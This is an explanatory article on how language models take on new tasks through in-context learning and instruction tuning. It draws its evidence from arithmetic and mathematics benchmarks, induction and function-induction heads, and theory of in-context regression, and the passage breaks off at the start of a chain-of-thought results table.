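# Instruction tuning and in-context learning: how language models take on new tasks, and the evidence from mathematics

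## What it means to give a language model a new task

In-context learning and instruction tuning are the two main ways to get a language model to do a task it wasn't trained for. With in-context learning, the user puts solved examples of the task in the prompt. With instruction tuning, developers train the model further on many other tasks, each described in words, so that it can do a new task from a description alone. Researchers developed both methods mainly on language tasks such as translation and question answering. It is less clear whether either method also works for mathematics, partly because "new task" can mean several different things.

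### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

A language model takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, the OpenAI model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion weights. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

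Web text includes homework and textbooks, so predicting it well takes some arithmetic. But training rewards a likely next token, which may not belong to a valid derivation. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch as one cause of mathematical errors. The survey opens with a model's solution to a word problem about flowers. Every step is correct and the steps lead to 5, but the last line gives the answer as 6.

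The prompt is the text that a user gives the model. Someone who wants a pretrained model to do a particular task can change the prompt or the weights.

In-context learning changes only the prompt. Write x for the problem, y for the answer, D for the demonstrations (solved examples) and θ for the weights. The answer is then a sample:

y ~ p(y | D, x; θ)

The weights θ do not change, so D has no effect once the user deletes it. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the method a little differently: the model scores a fixed list of candidate answers and picks the one with the highest score. That suits classification, but a word problem comes with no such list, so in mathematics the model normally writes its answer token by token.

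Fine-tuning changes the weights first. Training on pairs of inputs and answers turns θ into θ′, and the model then answers without demonstrations:

y ~ p(y | x; θ′)

The change stays in place for every later prompt, including prompts that have nothing to do with the training pairs. The two routes also differ in how much data they need. Brown and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, whereas they typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, because no more would fit into the 2,048 tokens it could take at once. They called prompting with several demonstrations "few-shot" and prompting with an instruction alone "zero-shot". (Elsewhere in machine learning, as Dong and colleagues point out, few-shot learning means updating a model's parameters on a handful of examples. Here it never does.)

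Zero-shot prompting can be hard because the prompt leaves the task unclear, even to someone with the skill to do it. Brown and colleagues give the example of asking for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash. A person who knew all the records still could not tell what format the table should have or what to include, but one demonstration would show them. So when demonstrations raise a model's score, they may have supplied a method, or they may only have clarified what kind of answer the user wanted.

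Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning that is supposed to help a model with tasks outside its training data, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produces a model for the task in that data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten templates for each of 62 existing datasets. Most of these templates stated the dataset's task in plain language. They then trained a pretrained model with 137 billion weights on the whole mixture. The training still consists of predicting tokens.

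The two routes overlap in practice. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) note in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that even base models, which have had no instruction tuning, respond to instructions to some degree, and they treat instruction following as a form of in-context learning. An instruction-tuned model can also receive demonstrations in its prompt. A comparison between "prompting" and "tuning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the prompt contained and how the developers had trained the model.

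Many recent models, including most of the recent mathematical ones, are also trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This also changes the weights, but the model trains on its own output, so nobody has to supply worked solutions.

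### One problem in four forms

The problem below adapts one about hair clips in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which reproduces it from a well-known set of school problems. The answer is 72.

| Form | Text | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction (zero-shot) | Solve this problem and give a number. A shop sells 48 kites in April and half as many in May. How many kites does it sell in the two months? | Fixed |
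| Few-shot prompt | Problem: Ana has 12 pens and buys 3 more. How many pens does she have? Answer: 15. Problem: A bus carries 30 people; 10 get off and 4 get on. How many are on the bus? Answer: 24. Problem: A shop sells 48 kites in April and half as many in May. How many kites does it sell in the two months? Answer: | Fixed |
| Few-shot prompt with worked steps | Problem: Ana has 12 pens and buys 3 more. How many pens does she have? Answer: 12 + 3 = 15. The answer is 15. Problem: A bus carries 30 people; 10 get off and 4 get on. How many are on the bus? Answer: 30 − 10 = 20 people stay on. 20 + 4 = 24. The answer is 24. Problem: A shop sells 48 kites in April and half as many in May. How many kites does it sell in the two months? Answer: | Fixed |
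| Training pair for instruction tuning | Input: Solve this problem and give a number. A shop sells 48 kites in April and half as many in May. How many kites does it sell in the two months? Target: In May it sells 48 ÷ 2 = 24 kites. 48 + 24 = 72. The answer is 72. | Changed, so that the target becomes more probable after the input |

A base model given only the instruction may well continue with another exercise, since one exercise usually follows another on a worksheet. The few-shot prompt makes that unlikely, because a number has already followed the word "Answer" twice. If the demonstrations include worked steps, the model will probably continue with a chain of thought, writing the 24 before it has to produce the 72.

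The training pair has the same input as the bare instruction, but the developer also supplies the target and updates the weights on it, along with thousands of pairs from other tasks. After this training, the kite problem is no longer a useful test of that model.

### Five senses of "unseen"

Test designers avoid this by using problems the model has not seen, but "unseen" can describe at least five situations, and people often cite results from one as evidence about another.

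1. A new problem of a familiar type. The model has trained on many "half as many" problems, and the test asks about 52 umbrellas.
2. The same skill in another dataset or format. The sum is the same, but it comes from a different collection, or as a multiple-choice question, or with the April and May sales in a table.
3. A task type left out of training. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by task and, to test on one cluster, trained a fresh model on the others. They even dropped paraphrasing from training when the test was natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), because the two are so close. The equivalent here would be an instruction-tuning mixture with no mathematics in it.
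4. A rule that the model has probably never met. Let a ◇ b stand for 3a − b, and ask for 7 ◇ 4. The answer is 17, and the model has to get the rule from the prompt.
5. A problem nobody has solved. No training text can contain the solution. There is no answer key either, so the model has to produce something that others can check, such as a proof.

A task type left out of instruction tuning may still appear in pretraining. A model tuned only on translation and summaries was pretrained on many web pages, some of which will have contained sums. If the model can then do arithmetic, the tuning has carried over to a task type it left out, but that success does not show that the model worked out arithmetic from nothing. An invented rule is only probably new to the model, since nobody can rule out a similar rule somewhere in trillions of tokens. Lampinen and colleagues distinguish learning a novel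 task in context from recovering one from training. Brown and colleagues had already left open which of these happens, saying in a footnote that their terms are meant to cover both.

The list is not ordered by difficulty. A child can apply the ◇ rule, and a standard textbook technique, applied in the right place, might solve an open problem.

### The tests and the scores

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with 1,000 of them for testing. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) released MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. MATH-500 consists of the 500 MATH test problems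 that *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) kept for testing after moving the other 4,500 into its training data. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong school students. According to its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), each paper has 15 questions and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

MATH was very hard for models when it appeared. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 6.9 percent. On a sample of 20 problems, a doctoral student who did not much like mathematics scored 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent. By 2025, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), an ongoing evaluation on new contests, described both GSM8K and MATH as mostly saturated. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored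 95 percent on the two AIME papers of 2025, compared with 84.4 percent for the top 1 percent of human entrants. The older tests can still separate small or early models, and most of the experiments on in-context learning and instruction tuning used such models.

AIME is also small, with only 30 problems across two exam papers. Balunovic and colleagues sample four answers to each problem and compute the uncertainty as if all 120 answers were independent, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points for a score of 90 percent. Answers to the same problem are not fully independent, so the true standard error is probably larger, and gaps of two or three points between models on AIME deserve very little weight.

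The usual score is accuracy, the share of problems with a correct final answer. Pass@k is more generous: it counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing a larger number of samples, n, counting the c correct ones, and working out the chance that a random k of the n would include at least one of them:

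pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the n − c wrong samples) ÷ (ways to choose k from all n)

Chen and colleagues average this over the problems. For a problem with 10 samples, of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 20 percent and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 percent. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 67 percent, but they show that it is biased.

They also describe pass@k as the score of a model whose best answer is picked by an oracle, which no user has. The measure still helps show whether training has added new correct answers or only made the model give existing ones more often. In the second case, pass@1 can rise while pass@100 hardly moves or even falls. When Cobbe and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on GSM8K, its score with one guess kept rising slowly, while its score with 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes through the data and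 then dropped. However, a high k rewards guessing. On AIME, 100 random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would include the right answer about one time in ten.

F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). It makes sense for short prose answers but very little sense for arithmetic, where the wrong answer "71 kites" scores 50 percent against the reference "72 kites".

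### Why mathematics is a good test, and its two hazards

Most language tasks are graded by judgement or by rough measures like F1, but a mathematical problem usually has one right answer, which a program can check. MATH solutions put the final answer in a marked box, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote rules for which answers count as the same, so that 0.5 matches 1/2 and a missing unit is not penalised. Problems are also easy to vary. If 48 kites are changed to 52, the right answer changes from 72 to 78, and a model that still gives 72 has probably remembered the original. One can add a step, swap the names or make up an operation and still know the right answer, which few other subjects allow.

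Test problems can leak into a model's training data. Contest problems and their solutions appear on the web within days, and pretraining data includes text from the web. In 2020, Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3's test sets for overlap with its training text. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that AIME 2024 had leaked into the training of most leading models. They add that developers can also contaminate a test without training on it, by using its scores to choose between versions of a model. They therefore run models on a contest as soon as it takes place and flag any model released later. This protection is temporary. AIME 2025 was new to the models of early 2025, but those of late 2026 could have trained on it, so *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, pairs it with the 33 problems of a February 2026 contest.

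The other hazard is faulty answer extraction. The grading program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and it can miss a correct one because the model wrote it in an odd notation, left out the box or ran into a length limit. On a 30-problem test, missing one correct answer lowers the score by more than three percentage points. Balunovic and colleagues have a second language model judge each answer alongside their rule-based program, and a person reviews the cases where the two disagree. Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both warn that checking only the final answer can also give full marks to solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning.

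Extraction errors affect some models more than others. A base model that solves the kite problem and then rambles on may score zero, while the same model after a little tuning ends with "The answer is 72" and scores full marks, even though it is no better at arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did something similar when they fine-tuned their model on its own correct solutions to MATH training problems. They state that this step was meant to teach the model a format and no new skills. Someone who measured accuracy before and after such a step could easily mistake the change in format for a gain in mathematical ability. To avoid this, an experimenter can give the untuned model demonstrations of the expected format, or have people read both models' outputs.

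## How a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt

### GPT-3's arithmetic

To find out how much arithmetic GPT-3 could do from a prompt alone, Brown and colleagues wrote ten kinds of simple problem and gave the model 2,000 random problems of each kind. A typical one read "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A:", and only the exact answer counted. They ran each test with no demonstrations, with one, and with 50. The demonstrations gave answers without any working. For six of the ten kinds, GPT-3 got these percentages right:

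| Problem | No demonstrations | One | Fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| One-digit expressions such as 6 + (4 × 8) | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

One demonstration raised GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition from 77 percent to almost 100. A single solved sum cannot teach addition, so GPT-3 very probably had the skill already, and the example only made clear what sort of text should come next. On five-digit sums, GPT-3 was still wrong nine times out of ten even with 50 demonstrations.

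Model size mattered more than demonstrations. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights got 55.5 percent of two-digit additions right after 50 demonstrations, fewer than the full model got right without any.

Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums during pretraining. They searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. For subtraction they found 2. They also noticed that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than a missing memorised answer.

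Much smaller models have since exceeded these scores. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports between 98.5 and 100 percent on simple addition and subtraction for four base models, two of which have 7 or 8 billion weights. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), a study of addition in Google's small model Gemma-2-2b, found that adding demonstrations beyond the second hardly changed accuracy.

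### Common numbers and rare numbers

A search for exact sums can miss subtler effects of the training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for such effects in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They chose it because anyone can download its training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile, then had GPT-J multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50.

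With two demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy on "24 times something" and on "23 times something" differed by more than 20 points, although a person who can do one can do the other. Razeghi and colleagues measured this effect across all the numbers by subtracting the average accuracy on the least common tenth from the average accuracy on the most common tenth. The gap was 77.6 points for multiplication, where overall accuracy was only 35.9 percent, and 16.8 points for addition, where overall accuracy was 88.2 percent. Raising the number of demonstrations from 2 to 16 barely changed either gap.

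Razeghi and colleagues concluded that researchers should check a model's scores against its pretraining data before crediting it with reasoning. Their result makes it hard to believe that GPT-J had a general method for multiplying. But it does not show that frequency caused the errors, and they make no causal claim. Common numbers are often easy to multiply by, as 10, 20 and 50 are. Each tenth of the list holds only about ten numbers, so a few round ones could account for a good part of the gap. The rare numbers are also rare only relative to the others, since they still appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

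One of their other tasks showed no frequency gap. GPT-J converted decades to years perfectly after 16 demonstrations, for common and rare numbers alike, presumably because the rule is just to add a zero. Likewise, a model that gets essentially every simple sum right, as the 2025 models do, can't show a frequency gap on those sums, though it could still have one on harder problems.

### Induction heads

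Demonstrations can affect a model's answer even though its weights stay fixed. The explanation lies in the model's internal workings. Modern language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates those lists. Attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, do part of this updating. For each token, a head divides a total attention weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, then adds the weighted mix of their information to the token's list.

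*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described how two attention heads can work together to continue a pattern. Suppose the prompt is "Velm 7, Orto 3, Velm", with each word and number a single token.

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token onto the token after it. The list for "7" now includes the fact that "Velm" came just before.
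2. At the second "Velm", a head in a later layer puts most of its weight on tokens that followed an earlier "Velm". Here that means the 7.
3. This second head, the induction head, raises the probability that the next token is 7.

The procedure works for words that never occurred in training, because it depends only on the repetition. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on random tokens repeated twice. They suggest that similar heads match tokens that are alike but not identical, and that this looser matching could account for most in-context learning.

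Olsson and colleagues' best evidence comes from small models. During a short period early in training, induction heads form and the model abruptly gets better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models cannot form the pair of heads and do not go through this period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form sooner, the improvement also came sooner. Switching the heads off in small trained models removed much of the ability. The evidence for large models is weaker, and Olsson and colleagues rate it as medium and mostly correlational.

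Their measure of in-context learning is also a problem, because it scores how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as getting answers right after a few demonstrations. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. It also examined a second kind of component, function-vector heads, whose output represents the task as a whole. If researchers record these heads' output after several country–capital pairs and add it to the model's computation on a prompt with no demonstrations, the model tends to answer with capitals.

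Yin and Steinhardt disabled each kind of head in turn, sparing any that scored highly as both. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced it sharply. The pattern was reversed on the older measure, which explains most of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues. Many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, but none changed from function-vector heads to induction heads, so induction may help models develop the mechanism that matters more for few-shot prompts.

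Yin and Steinhardt tested language tasks, such as finding a word's opposite or translating it. Arithmetic adds a complication because the answer to a new sum usually isn't in the prompt for the model to copy.

### Off-by-one addition

In the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", ordinary arithmetic gives 6, but the pattern in the examples gives 7. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) tested six open models on prompts like this in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, using numbers up to 999 and keeping the right answer out of the examples. All six models picked up the pattern to some degree and improved with more examples. Llama-3 (8 billion weights) and Phi-4 (14 billion) were nearly perfect after eight.

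Ye and colleagues then traced the computation in Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion weights. They ran the model on two nearly identical prompts, one with correct sums and one with off-by-one sums, and copied the outputs of individual heads from the first run into the second. If copying a head's output moved the answer from 7 back towards 6, that head was helping to add the 1. They found three groups of heads, which seem to work as follows.

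- At each "=" sign in the demonstrations, the early layers compute the ordinary sum. After "1+1=" the model is set to produce 2, but the prompt continues with 3. At the 3, one group of heads draws on the preceding "=" sign, and so picks up the mismatch between the 2 and the 3.
- At the last "=" sign, where the early layers have computed 6, a second group draws on the earlier answers, collects the mismatch and adds "one more" to the computation. Ye and colleagues call these function-induction heads, because they carry over a function (add 1) where an induction head carries over a token.
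- A third group, in the last two layers, combines the results into the final answer, 7.

To test this account, they disabled six function-induction heads. With 16 demonstrations and one-digit numbers, Gemma-2 had been getting 86 percent of the off-by-one sums right. Without the six heads, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Disabling six random heads made almost no difference. So the model needs these heads to add the extra 1, but not to do ordinary addition.

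Adding the 1 takes several heads. If the ordinary answer is x, one head makes x + 1 more likely, another makes x less likely, another makes every digit above x more likely, and another makes x − 1 less likely. Ye and colleagues checked this on a prompt that involves no addition, "2=2, 3=?". When they added the outputs of nine such heads to the model's computation on that prompt, the answer rose by 1.

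The same six heads also matter for other tasks with a similar twist. Ye and colleagues tested sums that are off by two, multiple-choice questions in which every answer letter shifts by one, and a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed distance along the alphabet. Disabling the heads sharply reduced accuracy on each twisted task and moved the model back towards the ordinary version. The model kept some ability on the cipher and the multiple-choice questions, so other heads must contribute to those tasks.

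Their last task was addition in base 8, where the digits run from 0 to 7 and a column carries at 8. The base-8 answer matches the ordinary one when there is no carry, as in 60 + 16, which is 76 in both, but differs when there is one. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41, so the last digit has to go up by 2. And 13 + 35 is 50 instead of 48, so both digits have to change. Gemma-2 was given 32 demonstrations and then 100 problems of each type. When no change was needed, it left 93 of the answers alone. But it made the right change in only 14 of the problems like 25 + 16 and 16 of those like 13 + 35. It had learned, roughly, to add 2 sometimes, but not the rule for when to do so.

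A test with many carry-free problems would have given Gemma-2 a respectable score for base-8 addition despite this failure. The failure also shows the limit of the mechanism, as far as anyone has traced it. Every task in the study consists of a familiar operation followed by a shift, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that the same heads would handle other functions. They found similar groups of heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and, somewhat less clearly, Mistral. In Llama-2, the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, and none of them is among the function-vector heads that earlier work had found in the first 20 layers. In-context learning apparently uses different parts of a model for different tasks.

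### Linear regression inside a prompt

Tracing heads in a full language model is slow and gives an incomplete picture. A second line of research trains small transformers on a task, usually linear regression, that is so simple that one can write down exactly what a good learner would do. Each prompt contains pairs of numbers (x, y) that follow a rule y = wx, with a different w in every prompt, and then a new input x_q for which the model must predict y. The prompts contain no language.

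An ordinary program could find w by gradient descent. It starts from a guess, works out in which direction the error falls fastest, and moves that way by an amount that depends on a step size η. Take half the sum of squared errors as the measure of error:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w x_i − y_i)²

The slope of L at w is Σ (w x_i − y_i) x_i. At a starting guess of w = 0 this equals −Σ y_i x_i, so one step downhill gives

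w = η Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction for the new input is

η Σ y_i x_i x_q

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and η = 0.2. The first pair contributes 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, and the second contributes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. The prediction is 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, which is correct because both pairs follow y = 2x.

One step gives the right answer here only because 0.2 is the ideal step size for these inputs (1 divided by 1² + 2²). With the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the same η would give 0.2 × 60 = 12, twice the right answer. If a model's step size is fixed, it can at best work well on average.

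The formula matters because an attention head can compute it. A head adds up information from earlier tokens, weighted by how well each matches the current one. If the weight on each pair is x_i x_q and the information it passes on is y_i, the total is Σ y_i x_i x_q, and the head's learned parameters can supply the η. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one layer of this kind can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent. (They average the error over the N examples, so their η/N is the η used here.) They had to leave out softmax, the function that ordinary attention uses to make the weights positive and add up to 1.

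To test whether training would produce a layer that performs a gradient descent step, von Oswald and colleagues trained one on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples and inputs of ten numbers. The layer's errors matched those of a single gradient step, even on inputs of a different size from those in training. Its weights also matched the ones in their proof, after allowing for equivalent ways of writing them. Deeper models behaved like several steps of gradient descent with an added correction that sped up convergence.

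These small models do learn from the examples, entirely while processing the prompt. The experiments do not show whether GPT-3 does anything similar with a list of sums. Large language models keep the softmax, train on text, and receive each demonstration as a string of tokens, while the small models receive a ready-made pair of numbers. Similar behaviour would also be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any good method for fitting a line gives nearly the same predictions on easy data. Von Oswald and colleagues conjecture that language models use related mechanisms, but expect their result to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

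### Why the model does not just memorise its training tasks

Small transformers that train on enough different tasks handle new ones. This is puzzling when the training problems use only a fixed list of values for w. The best possible strategy in training is then to memorise the list and use whichever value best fits the examples in the prompt, but a model that did this would fail on any new w.

Turnbull and Simon (2026) give exact formulas for both strategies in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. The memorising strategy predicts with a weighted average of the training tasks, and a task's weight shrinks exponentially as its squared error on the examples grows. The generalising strategy fits a line to the examples alone, using ridge regression, a version of ordinary line-fitting that pulls the slope slightly towards zero.

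The memorising strategy and ridge regression can give very different answers. Suppose the training list contains only w = 1 and w = 2.5, and the prompt again shows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The squared errors add up to 5 for w = 1 and 1.25 for w = 2.5. If the training data had noise with a variance of 0.25, the memorising strategy weights w = 2.5 about 1,800 times as heavily as w = 1, so it predicts almost exactly 7.5 for the query 3. Ridge regression predicts about 5.7, much closer to the true value of 6.

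Turnbull and Simon argue that the model moves towards memorising but comes very close to the generalising strategy on the way. They wrote the memorising strategy as a sum of simpler and more complicated terms, and showed that the simpler terms appear first as training data accumulates.

At first, the model predicts with the average of all the training tasks, whatever the prompt contains. It then learns a term that multiplies y_i, x_i and x_q. This is the same product as in the single step of gradient descent, and it works for new tasks because it depends on very little about the training list, mainly its average and overall spread. The model learns terms that depend on finer irregularities in the list, such as lopsidedness or heavy tails, only later. These terms pull each prediction towards the nearest memorised task. Error on the training tasks falls throughout, while error on new tasks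 falls and then rises.

The theory covers kernel regression, which compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity and does not develop internal features. This makes the result possible to calculate, but transformers do develop such features, so Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks. They adjusted some of the lists to reduce or remove the irregularity that should set off memorising first. On an unadjusted list, the transformers generalised and then began to memorise. They memorised later when the irregularity was reduced, and kept generalising until training ended when it was removed. All the lists had the same number of tasks, so the number alone could not have caused the difference.

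This explains why models can learn in context for part of their training and later stop doing so, which had puzzled earlier researchers. However, the analysis covers only linear regression on normally distributed inputs. Turnbull and Simon believe the same happens more widely, and leave natural language to future work. If they are right, a language model can learn from examples in its prompt partly because its training stops before it has memorised everything it could.

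### Capturing what the demonstrations contribute

Other work from 2026 goes back to full language models and tries to isolate the effect of the demonstrations, so that researchers can measure it or apply it without them. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an identity that holds for every attention head:

u = w u′ + b

Here u is the head's output with demonstrations in the prompt, and u′ is what the output would be if the head ignored them. The number w (not the slope in the regression problem) is the share of the head's attention that still goes to the rest of the prompt, and b is the information from the demonstrations. The identity follows from how attention works and is true of any text, so it explains nothing by itself. Xiong and colleagues found by experiment that w and b stay fairly stable from one problem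 to the next within a task. They could therefore average both over 32 problems and apply the averages to a new problem with no demonstrations in the prompt. They call the stored values a task operator.

On Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, this recovered most of what eight demonstrations had added:

| Test | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.5 | 89.4 | 86.2 |
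| MATH-500 | 23.6 | 55.8 | 51.2 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0 | 43.8 | 39.1 |

Earlier methods stored the task as a fixed list of numbers and added it at certain points. On the same model, one such method reached 81.1 percent on GSM8K, 28 percent on MATH-500 and 1.6 percent on reversing sequences. A fixed addition has the same effect whatever the input, which is enough for a task like capitalizing letters. Multiplying by w makes the effect depend on the current problem. Xiong and colleagues also intervened on the tokens of the problem itself as well as on the fixed wording around it, which mattered for reversing a sequence.

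The gain on MATH-500 is large, but eight examples can hardly have taught Qwen3-4B competition mathematics. Since an average over other problems recovers most of the gain, the demonstrations must mainly have supplied something common to the whole task, such as a way of approaching problems or presenting answers. The experiment does not separate those two. The gain also depends on the model. On MATH-500, eight demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 27.6 to 28.8 percent, and the task operator left it slightly below its original score.

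Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for where a model stores the task. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a factual relation, such as country and capital, followed by a new query. The model answered 66 percent of queries correctly when the examples were correct, and 40 percent when the answers in the examples were scrambled. They then copied a small part of the model's internal state from the run with correct examples into the scrambled run. The state for one token has 4,096 dimensions. Replacing 73 of them raised accuracy to 60.5 percent, recovering 79 percent of the lost accuracy, while replacing the other 4,023 had no effect on accuracy.

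Tang and colleagues could also change the task by inserting this part of the state from a prompt about a different relation. The model's answer switched to that relation in 58.8 percent of cases, compared with 2.3 percent when they inserted a random part of the same size. So the model seems to hold the current relation in a compact form. But they made the replacement in layer 30 of 32, and by then the state may already contain much of the answer. They tested no mathematical relations, and they do not claim that all of in-context learning is this compact.

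### Recognising a task or learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) names two ways a model could use the examples in its prompt. In task recognition, the examples show which familiar task the user wants, and the model applies what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, the model learns a new relation between inputs and answers from the examples. Only task learning needs the answers in the examples to be correct.

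Pan and colleagues used this difference to separate task recognition from task learning on classification tasks, with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. Recognition alone gave reasonable scores, but it did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared as models grew, and it kept improving as demonstrations were added.

In simple arithmetic, a model mostly seems to recognize a task it already knows. In the experiments of Razeghi and colleagues, GPT-J got 1.6 percent of additions right with no demonstrations, 88.2 percent with two, and 88.6 percent with 16. Nearly all of the improvement came with the first two demonstrations, as one would expect if the examples only had to identify the task. Lampinen and colleagues point out that on some common kinds of task, including mathematics, a list of problems without any solutions can improve a model's answers.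 This is an even clearer sign of recognition, because the model can't learn a method from such a list. The factual relations that Tang and colleagues used are also a case of recognition, since countries and their capitals appeared together many times in Llama-3's pretraining data.

Other results are hard to explain as recognition. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 words with stray punctuation marks or spaces between the letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. It recovered 8 percent of the words with no demonstrations, 45 percent with one and 67 percent with 100. They took this as evidence of learning because such strings are probably rare in training text, though they could not confirm this. GPT-3 never learned to read words backwards, even from 100 examples. Off-by-one addition is better evidence because the pattern in the prompt contradicts what the model learned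 in pretraining, and experimenters can remove the off-by-one step while leaving ordinary addition intact.

Even there, the model mostly used skills it already had. Gemma-2 recognised addition and learned only to add the extra 1, and it could not learn when to make the change in base 8. Razeghi and colleagues had found a similar weakness in GPT-J when they replaced the word "plus" with the symbol "#", so that the model had to infer the symbol's meaning from the examples. After 16 examples it got 26 percent right, against 89 percent when the prompt used the word. GPT-J could add the numbers, but it could not reliably tell from the examples that it should. Its score with "#" was still rising, up from 8 percent after two examples, which fits the pattern that Pan and colleagues found for task learning.

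However, a score that rises with more demonstrations doesn't prove that the model is learning a new task. GPT-3's score on five-digit addition also rose between one demonstration and fifty, although addition was not new to it. The two abilities may even interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both through pretraining and found that they compete, and that models in which they compete more do worse at in-context learning overall.

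In mathematics, a higher score on familiar problems, such as those in GSM8K and MATH, is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything from its prompt. A much better test is to teach the model an invented operation, such as a ◇ b = 3a − b, only through examples, using problems that a more familiar rule would get wrong.

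## Worked solutions as examples in mathematics

GPT-J could add numbers after a couple of demonstrations, but demonstrations helped little with word problems that took several steps. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, on the GSM8K word problems. It solved 10.4 percent of them with no demonstrations and 15.6 percent with either two or eight.

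Each of these demonstrations gave a problem and its answer without working. A model that follows this format has to answer immediately, and it runs through only a fixed number of layers before each token. For the kite problem, it would have to work out the 24 kites sold in May and add them to the 48 without writing the 24 down. More demonstrations in the same format do not make this easier.

### Demonstrations with written steps

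Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the problems in the demonstrations and rewrote the answers. In one problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary demonstration would just give the answer, 11. Theirs first works out that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6, and only then gives the 11. They called such steps a chain of thought. They wrote eight of these demonstrations by hand, without tuning the wording, and used the same eight on four collections of word problems. On GSM8K, the models got these percentages right:

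| Model | Weights | Answers only | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
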